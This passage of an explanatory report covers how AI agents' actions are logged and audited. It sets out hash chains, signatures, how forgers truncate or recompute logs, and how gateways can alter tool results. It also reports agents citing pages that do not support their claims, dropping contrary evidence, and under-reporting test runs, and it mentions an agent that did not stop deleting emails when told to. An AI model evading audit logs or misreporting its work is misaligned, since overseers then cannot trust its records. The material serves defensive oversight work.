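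*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines two of these log writers. Its software intercepts each tool call inside the agent's program and sends it to a gateway, which allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision. A call that the agent makes outside the intercepted software never reaches the gateway or its log.

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep its records in a store that the agent cannot modify. Even then, an attacker might steer the agent onto an unlogged route, or flood the harness with events until a buffer overflows. They list both as open problems.

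### Comparing two independent logs

In the contract run where the agent sent 60 emails, suppose the harness's log contains only 59 email calls. Nothing in that log looks wrong. The mail server's log lists 60 messages from the agent's account, so the auditor knows that one entry is missing. If the harness gives every email an identifier and the mail server stores it, a program can find the message by matching the two lists:

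| Harness log | Mail server log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Entry | The agent sent the email |
| No entry | Entry | The harness lost an entry, or the email went out by another route |
| Entry | No entry | The call failed before it reached the server, or the server lost an entry |
| No entry | No entry | There was no email, or both logs missed it |

Copilot's customers had fewer records to compare. Korman explains that, by design, the audit log records a file access through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access. When the interaction record omitted the file, customers apparently had no file-access record to check it against.

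Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. Oathpost, the system in the study, decides whether each tool call may run and logs the decision. A test client kept its own list of every request and answer, and a program compared that list with the log. Over 70 runs, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as database crashes, network failures and full storage, while the client sent 155,946 requests. Every decision the client received was in the log exactly once.

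Oathpost does this by saving the entry before it answers. If it cannot save the entry, it returns an error, and the client then either refuses the call or lets it run and marks the gap. The client lets the call run by default, so a company that wants to block unrecorded actions has to change the setting.

To confirm that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also changed the setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs with a database crash, seven entries disappeared after the client had received the decisions, but the log's own check for tampering passed every time.

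There were also 287 requests for which the log contained a decision but the client got no answer. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6%, arrived after the two-second limit at which a normal client gives up. An entry recording that an email was allowed is therefore not evidence that it was sent, so the auditor still needs the mail server's log.

Two logs help only if a single fault can't remove the same entry from both. A copy of the harness's log in another data centre protects against a disk failure, but any entry missing from the original is also missing from the copy. If two programs send their records through one collector, a fault in the collector can remove an entry from both logs. Shaw cites a company whose gateway silently lost audit records in production because of a fault in its first queue for them. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking rules, discards its oldest decision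 records when its memory buffer is full.

### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

Someone may also alter entries after the system saves them. *Append-only* storage accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted. This stops the agent and ordinary users, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to bypass it.

A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable, because each entry includes the fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the contract run, with invented fingerprints of four characters instead of the usual 64:

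| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned 100 contracts | None | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Manager approved draft 58 | 3fa9 | b27c |
| 3 | Agent sent draft 60 to a consultant | b27c | 71d0 |

Nobody approved draft 60. To hide this, someone changes "58" to "60" in entry 2. An auditor then checks the chain:

1. The auditor computes the fingerprint of entry 1 and gets 3fa9. Entry 2 contains the same value, so this link is intact.
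2. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the edited entry 2 and gets e804.
3. Entry 3 still contains b27c, so the chain is broken between entries 2 and 3.

The auditor now knows that the entries are inconsistent, but not who changed them or what the original text was. A software fault could also cause the inconsistency.

A more careful forger would also replace b27c with e804 in entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 71d0 to, say, 4c16, but no later entry contains the old value, so the chain still passes the check. In a longer log, the forger would have to recompute every later entry, which a program can do quickly. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of 71d0 kept where the forger could not reach it. That one value is enough to check all three entries, because it depends on all of them.

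*Digital signatures* make the forgery harder. The writer of the log signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can recompute the fingerprints but cannot produce valid signatures for the changed entries.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that uses these steps. The software first writes the entry in a fixed form, since even reordering its fields would change the fingerprint. It then signs the entry and adds the signature. The next entry's fingerprint covers the whole signed entry, including the signature. A checker verifies the fingerprints and any signatures, and confirms that the times never run backwards.

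Nian and colleagues turn these methods into a scale of integrity:

| Level | Method | What it takes to change entry 2 unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Write access |
| 1 | Append-only storage | Control of the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Write access, and recomputing every later entry |
| 3 | Signatures | Write access and the private key |

Only two of the surveyed approaches protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it leaves out who controls the storage and the keys. If the company that runs the agent holds the signing key, its level 3 log may deserve less trust in a dispute than a level 1 log stored by an outside firm. The methods work best together, since a chain in an ordinary database lacks the protection of append-only storage.

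### Deleting the end of the log

If the forger deletes entry 3 completely, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Likewise, Shaw's seven lost entries went unnoticed because the crash removed the newest part of the log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents from different organisations, reports the same weakness. Its signed log exposed edits to fields such as the tool, time and model, but not deletions at the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

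Sharif's format includes a recommended closing entry with a fingerprint that covers the whole session. A missing closing entry is a warning sign, although a crash would also prevent it from being written.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) goes further by publishing fingerprints outside the company. Its recorder groups entries into batches of 100 and repeatedly combines their fingerprints in pairs until one is left. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, lets an outsider check that an entry belongs to the batch without seeing the contents of the others. The recorder links each batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting fingerprint on a public blockchain.

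The researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the number of positions at which each version of the recorder revealed the change:

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
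| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only the last entry, as in the contract example. The batches covered that entry because the recorder had already saved a fingerprint of the full batch. But an attacker who controls the machine could delete the end of the log along with those fingerprints, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting this requires a copy kept elsewhere.

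The bottom row describes a company that shows one log to its customer and a different one to a regulator. Both logs pass every internal check, but a published fingerprint exposes the deception because it can match only one of them.

Entries are exposed to tampering until the next publication, which happens every 100 seconds at one event per second and 100 events per batch. The researchers estimate the fees for 100,000 events at $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Many companies need neither network. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and two companies that trust the same timestamping service can use that service instead. The purchasing manager's company could also email the latest fingerprint to its outside accountants every hour.

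### Valid logs that mislead

No arrangement of fingerprints can reveal an event that was never logged. If the harness doesn't log the email to the consultant, it links the next entry to the previous one and the chain stays intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Shaw quotes a draft standard in which K. Zhang writes that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. Finding out requires a second log or other outside evidence.

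A valid entry can also contain a false result. Suppose the search tool reads an outdated copy of the register and returns an expiry date of 5 January 2027 for a contract that the supplier has renewed until 2029. The log then contains an exact record of the wrong date. A signature identifies who signed the entry, which may help in finding the error, but it doesn't show whether the date is right.

An operator that holds every key and controls the storage can change entry 2, recompute entry 3 and sign both again. External copies limit this only for entries they already cover. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred of the newest entries at a time had no signed checkpoint yet. An operator could also delay publication on purpose. External copies also don't help if the operator writes a false entry in the first place.

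An attacker who takes over the recording machine has the same power over new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim to protect only entries recorded before the attack. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that lets outsiders verify which code it is running, but they have not built this. Shah and Kathrotia likewise say their design does not handle a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the log.

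### How much time the protection takes

AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 calls, and 23.1 milliseconds or more to the slowest 1%. The added time covers intercepting the call, sending it to the gateway, scanning its contents and checking it against the rules. A model call often takes 1 to 30 seconds, so few users would notice the delay.

The test ran on a local deployment, and a gateway in another building would add network delay. AEGIS also stopped all 48 attacks in a set its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All 6 were database queries with an "or" condition. None of these tests checked whether somebody could alter the audit trail. Nian and colleagues reasonably cite the 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that tamper-evident records are practical, but most of the work that Yuan and colleagues list in that figure is checking calls,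 not protecting the log. The two papers also share authors.

Agent Flight Recorder measures only the time and storage that recording takes. Per event, the full version took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing the fingerprint for publication. These numbers come from artificial workloads on one computer. The researchers also replayed five real coding runs, which showed a similar pattern but contained only 38 events in total.

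*Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts the gateway inside the operating system, reports adding entries to a hash chain even faster, at 0.73 microseconds each. However, it writes to a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory in which new entries eventually overwrite old ones, so an auditor would need another program to save entries before they are lost.

Saving each entry to disk so that it survives a crash takes far longer than computing its fingerprint. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 records per second when it collected them in memory, but only about 242 when it forced each one to disk, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. In Oathpost, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second across five runs, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9.

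For the contract agent, a delay of 16 milliseconds on each of 60 emails adds up to about one second, which is worth accepting to ensure that no email leaves without a record. The tradeoff is harder for a company with thousands of agents writing to one chain. It could give each agent its own chain, or save entries in groups and accept a slightly longer wait for each.

### Draft standards at the IETF

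A shared format would make logs from different companies easier to compare. Individuals have submitted several drafts for agent audit records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted any of them as a standard, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

Sharif published the first version of *Agent Audit Trail* in March 2026 and had reached revision 11 by November. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. The March version gives August 2026 as the date for this requirement, but Shaw notes that a later amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

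Sharif's format protects privacy by storing fingerprints of tool arguments and results instead of the text, so an auditor of the contract run would need a separate copy of each email to see who received it. The March version also has record types for tool calls, delegation and errors, but none for a person's approval, so checking the company's approval rule would require an extra field. According to Shaw, the latest revision adds signed statements of completeness. The signer is answerable for the claim that nothing is missing, but an auditor still has to test that claim against another source.

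The drafts disagree about what should happen when logging fails. Shaw reports that Sharif requires a record before any high-risk action, and that a draft by Gruszka requires the system, before it releases an action, to save a record that the approval has been used. Liu and Ni argue that software which only observes an agent should generally let the agent continue. Blocking the action is better for payments and outside emails, but a failed log is a poor reason to stop an agent from reading a public web page.

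In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind asked the IETF in May 2026 for a meeting to form an official working group. The aim was to connect a user's request, the agents that passed it on, their permissions and the resulting actions, even when these involve several companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. A later request may have succeeded, because in November Shaw described AUDIT as a "birds of a feather" session, the IETF's term for such an exploratory meeting, and not yet a working group. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes records that would link separate events into one verifiable trail.

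### Checking results that pass through a gateway

So far, the signatures have come from the agent's side, with AEGIS and Sharif's format both using a key for each agent. They can show what the agent's software recorded, but not whether a tool's result changed before reaching that software.

Some gateways change results on purpose. Microsoft describes one for MCP that inspects each tool result before the agent gets it, to catch planted instructions and attempts to extract data. It also keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call. Suppose a gateway like this removes one of the 100 contracts because the supplier's name contains suspicious text, so the model receives 99. If the gateway logs only the version it passed on, its log will match the harness's log, and both will omit the contract.

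Ordinary internet encryption does not prevent this, because it protects data between two programs and the gateway is one of them. The gateway decrypts the result, inspects it and encrypts it again for the next connection.

With a *signed tool result*, the server in front of the register would sign the 100 rows, and the harness would check the signature with the server's public key. A change to the rows anywhere between the server and the harness would make the check fail. The signature should also cover the request's identifier and the time, or a faulty gateway could deliver last month's result with a signature that is still valid.

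Legitimate changes would also make the signature check fail. The gateway would have to pass on the original signature and its own signed statement of what it removed. Signing each row separately would let the harness verify the remaining 99, but the harness would also need a signed row count to detect the missing one. The signature covers only what the server sent, so once the harness cuts the list to 60 rows, the auditor has to rely on the harness's own records again.

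There is little evidence on gateways that alter results. Yuan and colleagues assume their gateway is trustworthy, and Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered only with entries that the recorder had already written. Neither group measured how often a result changes between the tool and the model.

A company can detect changes to results from its own tools without signatures. The server logs a fingerprint of each result it sends, and the harness logs a fingerprint of each result it receives. Sharif's format already has a field for the harness's fingerprint. If both compute the fingerprint from the same byte representation of the result, a mismatch means that something between them changed the data. The auditor can then ask the gateway's operator for that one result instead of searching all of them.

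## Tracing a claim back to its source

An auditor with a complete and unaltered log can check individual sentences in an answer. This matters most for research reports, because one report may draw on dozens of pages while the reader sees only a numbered link after each sentence.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the assistant whether to renew a contract with Tarnwell, an invented freight company. The assistant searches the web, reads the company's own delivery records and writes a two-page report that includes the sentence "Tarnwell delivered 96% of orders on time in 2025 [3]." The link opens a real page on Tarnwell's website about delivery times, and the manager might be satisfied after glancing at it.

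An auditor with the trace can check the sentence in six steps:

1. List everything the sentence asserts. Here that is the company, the measure (orders delivered on time), the figure and the year. The source has to support all four.
2. Follow the citation to the exact passage. The page contains one relevant line: "In 2025 we delivered more of our orders on time than ever before." It gives no percentage.
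3. Find the tool result that brought the page to the model. The fetch tool returned the whole page, so no size limit removed a figure. If a second model had summarised the page, the auditor would also need the full text.
4. Compare the tool result with the source as it stood that day. The company saved a copy, and the wording matches.
5. Search the rest of the trace for the figure, including forms such as "96 per cent" and "0.96". It appears once, in a search result from a trade magazine: "Tarnwell aims to deliver 96% of orders on time in 2025."
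6. Read what else the agent retrieved on the subject. The delivery records show that 440 of the company's 500 Tarnwell orders arrived on time in 2025, or 88%. The report never mentions this.

The assistant had reported a target as a result and attributed it to a page on the same subject. If step 5 had found nothing, the assistant might have calculated the figure from other numbers, reproduced it from its training data or made it up.

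The 88% covers only one customer's orders, so Tarnwell could still have reached 96% overall. But the manager would want to know about the lower figure before renewing.

The six steps answer three separate questions:

| Question | Where to look | Answer for the Tarnwell sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source support the claim? | The cited page, as it stood | No, it gives no figure |
| Did the model use that source? | An experiment | Not for the figure, which probably came from the magazine |
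| Did the report drop contrary evidence? | Everything the agent retrieved | Yes, the 88% |

A sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another. If Tarnwell's page had given 96% as the final result, the citation would have supported the claim even though the model took the number from the magazine.

### Does the source support the claim?

Researchers have measured support far more often than use or omission, because a grader needs only the claim and the source to check support. According to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), the ALCE benchmark introduced two common measures in 2023. *Citation recall* is roughly the share of claims that their citations support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. Audits that year already found unsupported citations in fluent answers.

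*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited claim and fetched the cited page, and a model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Tarnwell sentence would pass the checks for a working link and a relevant page but fail the check for support.

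More searching made the results worse. The researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of cited claims that the pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

A suspected cause of the decline in factual accuracy is that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who only clicks on a few links would not notice the decline.

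These scores may be somewhat harsh. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An uncited sentence could therefore count against the model even if the citation belonged only to a later sentence. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts.

Studies of commercial products have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks from real use of the AI search service Perplexity. The best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality.

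Onweller and colleagues also took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but their scores for Anthropic's models ranged from 52% to 77%. Newer models are unlikely to cite sources that much worse than the 2025 product, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in prompts and scoring rules. Buyers therefore can't reliably compare a 94% from one study with a 77% from another.

Errors can also arise when a page changes or disappears before a grader fetches it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided this by taking the documents from each system's log. They tested three open-source research systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

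Their method also traces each error to the agent that introduced it. The three systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open, so many of its unsupported sentences may still have been true. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors in final reports were statements that the system's own inputs did not support. Often the main agent had invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it, whereas the Tarnwell figure did appear somewhere in the trace.

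AI-Q performed better when its main agent received short extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. On 50 questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the size of the recall gain from extracts is uncertain. Extracts are also much easier than notes for an auditor to match with a source.

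Both the judges and the people who check them make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' method agreed exactly with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a study in which experts with PhDs checked claims from research reports in their own fields. They were right only 60.8% of the time on test claims with established answers, though the researchers had picked important and risky claims, which are probably harder than average. Checking whether a page contains "96%" is much easier, so auditors should start with figures, dates and names.

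### Did the model use the source?

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalisation*. They distinguish *citation correctness*, which requires that the source support the statement, from *citation faithfulness*, which also requires that the cited document was in the context and affected the statement. If a retrieved page names Berlin as the capital of Germany, the model's answer looks the same whether or not it used the page.

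The difference matters when sources change. If Tarnwell corrects a figure on its page, an assistant that relies on the page will report the new figure, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old figure and cite the corrected page.

The word "faithfulness" causes some confusion because many evaluation tools use it for support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a "citation faithfulness" of only 0.417 for GPT-5.5 and concludes that the model answered mostly from its training. But the score compares the answer with the retrieved text. It can show that they disagree, but not which text the model used. To find that out, a tester has to change something and see what happens:

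| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Adds words from the answer to a passage that the model did not cite | Whether the citation moves to that passage |
| Substitution | Replaces a fact in every passage that contains it | Whether the answer keeps the old fact |
| Removal | Deletes a document but keeps the original answer | How much less likely the answer becomes |
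| Replay | Deletes a document and reruns the later steps | Whether the agent searches or answers differently |
| Activation patching | Copies internal values from one run into another | Whether the model still adds a citation |

Wallat and colleagues planted words in documents given to Command R+, a model trained to cite retrieved documents. The model cited the altered documents in 12% of cases when they were chosen at random, 57% when they were relevant but it had not cited them before, and 55% when it had already cited them for something else.

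The last figure is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those documents again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control without the planted words. They planted words in relevant passages that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had not cited. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

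In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it measured how often a citation moves after somebody plants words in a passage, and nobody plants words in most documents. They also acknowledge that the citation may move just because the model is following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage does contain the words after planting.

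Substituting a different value in every passage gives a clearer result. If the model still reports the old value, its memory is the likely source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports such a test on several small models. Qwen2.5-7B put citations on all 35 claims it made from memory and on 373 of the 390 it took from the passages. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters each put citations on 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the passages. The test cannot detect memory use when the passage and the memory agree, which is probably the more common case.

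Removal puts a number on reliance. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) defines it as the average drop in log-probability per token when a document *d* disappears from the context *C* but the answer *y* stays the same:

reliance on *d* = [log P(*y* | *C*) − log P(*y* | *C* without *d*)] ÷ number of tokens in *y*

A positive value means the document made the answer more likely. The tester doesn't need to generate a new answer, so the calculation is quick, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change little, even if the model used both.

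A document can also affect an answer indirectly by leading the agent to its next search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document at a time from an agent's search results and replayed the rest of the run. It scored each document by how its removal affected the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Across 23,322 observations from 1,000 questions, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a conventional measure of the document's usefulness. An auditor who reads only the cited pages could therefore miss the document that determined where the agent looked.

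*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) also examined a model's internal processing, using activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to compare runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the decision to cite depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document, and less on the model's internal representation of the answer. The model might cite Tarnwell's page for similar reasons, since the page mentions Tarnwell, deliveries and 2025. The study tested one small model on short factual questions, and the method requires access to the model's weights, which commercial providers rarely give.

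For the Tarnwell sentence, substitution is the practical choice. The auditor changes 96% to 91% in the saved magazine snippet, reruns the report-writing step ten times, and counts how often 91% appears. If it appears in most runs, the report's 96% came from the magazine. The test requires the saved context and access to the same version of the model.

### Did the report leave out contrary evidence?

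A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every sentence has a supporting source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*. For example, an agent may ignore mixed results or apply a finding from one setting to all settings.

They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. A third then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading:

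| Systems | Claims scoring 3 or more, range across the question sets |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, with web search | 45–60% |
| DR Tulu and QUEST, two open research agents | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or more. The two people also disagreed with each other fairly often, which suggests the boundary is a matter of opinion.

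The agents often cited pages they had not opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which for Luna were typically about 585 characters long. The model would not have seen an exception further down the page. An auditor can quickly check whether an agent opened its sources by comparing its citations with the fetch calls in the trace.

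Giving the agents the full documents helped only modestly, as did instructing them to match their claims to the evidence. Doing both cut the share of materially misleading claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Smoothing was especially common in answers to questions about which of two options is better. The manager's question about renewal also pushes the assistant towards a definite answer.

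This method examines only the documents that a report cites. It would miss the 88% in the Tarnwell case, because the agent retrieved the delivery records but never cited them. To find that kind of omission, an auditor needs the full list of tool results. A model can first search them for anything that qualifies or contradicts the sentence, and a person can then read the passages it finds.

### Provenance graphs

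The auditor has now linked the Tarnwell sentence to a web page, a magazine snippet, delivery records and several tool calls. A *provenance graph* stores such links in a form a program can search. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides the basic vocabulary. *Entities* are things such as documents and figures, *activities* are events such as searches, and *agents* are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In the Tarnwell run, the snippet is an entity, the search that returned it is an activity, and both the manager and the assistant are agents in PROV's sense.

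PROV-AGENT, published in 2025, adapts this vocabulary to AI systems. It represents prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions, along with the workflow around them, according to Wang and colleagues' survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

The survey itself proposes nine relations in four families. They differ in how somebody can establish them:

| Family | Relations | How to establish them | Tarnwell example |
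|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Mostly from the log | A search generated the magazine snippet |
| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one text is a reworked version of another | The sentence reworks the snippet |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | Usually by changing something and rerunning | The figure changes when the snippet changes |
| Semantic | Support, contradict, invalidate | A person or model reads both texts | The cited page does not support 96% |

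The magazine snippet influenced the wording of the Tarnwell sentence, so it has a causal link to the sentence but no "support" link. Conversely, if Tarnwell's annual report gave 96% as the final result but the agent never opened it, the report would support the sentence without having influenced it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate a full graph of the run from a narrower view that shows only the evidence. Two very different runs can produce the same evidence view, so an auditor can't use it to reconstruct what the agent did.

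An ordinary citation is a *declared* link in their terms, because the model asserts it. They consider this the weakest kind of record. Links logged by the harness are stronger, and links that a person or model works out later fall in between.

Since more detailed logs would add little evidence about support or causation, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging support. For the Tarnwell report, this means that saving the context of the final model call takes priority over recording every token.

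The survey also finds that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets it catalogues evaluates the complete provenance chain. Citation benchmarks typically have no reference answers for memory or tool use, and tool-safety benchmarks typically have none for whether evidence supports a claim. A developer therefore has no standard way to show that a system can trace a claim through searches, memory, tool calls and other agents.

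The researchers acknowledge that their finding has limits. They built their set of 71 works by following citations from an initial 15, so they may have missed relevant benchmarks. They coded the works without an independent second coder, and 17 of the 71 had not been peer reviewed. The field is also moving quickly. Hirsch and colleagues' method, published two months after the survey, traces a sentence in a report back through several agents to the original document, which covers much of the chain for research reports.

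### LEDGER and the model that draws the links

Building such a graph by hand takes a long time. *LEDGER* proposes a review layer that builds it automatically while an agent works, linking claims to the files, commands and tests behind them. The prototype runs alongside OpenAI's Codex and needs no changes to the agent.

The graph has three layers, and only the lowest is a direct record:

| Layer | Contents | What produces it |
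|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls and results, with links to the transcript | A program with fixed rules |
| Evidence nodes | One action or one file, such as a command with its output | A model reading the records |
| Workflow nodes | A phase of the work, such as inspecting data or testing | A model reading the records |

The model also links the nodes, with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". An auditor should therefore trust a trace record more than a "supports" link. If this model made the same mistake as the assistant, it could link the Tarnwell sentence to the page on Tarnwell's website and label the link "supports". The reviewer would then see a second model confirm the error. LEDGER's developers acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The interface lets reviewers open the original records and see how the model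 built the graph.

They demonstrate the system on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. Its final message reported only one passing test run, but the graph showed both runs and what each had covered. In the other session, a reviewer could trace a reported daily pattern of air pollution back through a plot and tables to the script, including a failed first attempt.

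These examples show what a reviewer could find, but there is no evidence yet that LEDGER helps people audit. The developers did not compare reviewers with and without the graph, measure how long a review took or count the errors people caught. They also have not tested whether the system draws the same graph twice from the same session, which they list as future work. A company could run a small trial by planting errors like the Tarnwell figure in ten reports and giving half its reviewers the graph and the other half only the log. The trial should include some wrong "supports" links, to see whether reviewers still open the page.

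## Reviewing an agent's actions during and after a run

The purchasing manager can correct a wrong sentence in a report before relying on it, but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. While the agent is running, a person may still be able to stop a bad action. Once the run is over, they can only look for the cause, repair what they can and try to prevent a repeat.

### Ways to watch a run

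Coding agents have the most developed controls for live review. Claude Code has four common ones, and the contract agent could have the same:

| Control | What the manager sees | What the manager could catch | What the manager would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | One email, before it goes out | A wrong recipient or a bad draft | A fault that shows only across many emails |
| Plan | "Search the register, draft the emails, send them" | A misunderstanding of the task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
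| Activity display | A line for each tool call | An unexpected tool, or a sudden burst of emails | Anything the line leaves out |
| Interruption | Whatever caused the alarm | The remaining emails | The emails that have already gone |

None of the four shows the 80 contracts that never reached the model.

Whether a person can interrupt an agent in time also depends on how fast it acts. If the agent sends an email every two seconds, it sends all 60 in two minutes, and 15 go out before a manager who takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and react can stop it. The stop control should act directly on the harness, because a typed "stop" is only more text for the model. In the inbox case described earlier, typed orders did not end the deletions.

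In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default, and their approval prompts appear in the main session with the subagent's name. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc at one of these prompts denies only that tool call, and the subagent keeps running. The agent can also ask the user multiple-choice questions, which normally stay open until somebody answers. Users can set a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which the agent proceeds on its own judgement if nobody has answered.

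### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The contrast suggests that people give more thought to a single plan for the whole task than to dozens of individual commands. But users may have rejected many safe plans simply because they wanted changes, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

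Users who approve 97% of commands aren't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence that many people would rather not review commands at all. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

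New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to an Anthropic usage study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts the study. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked.

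In the same study, new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, since a user who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. For the same reason, the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes overall.

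### What 1,053 testers caught

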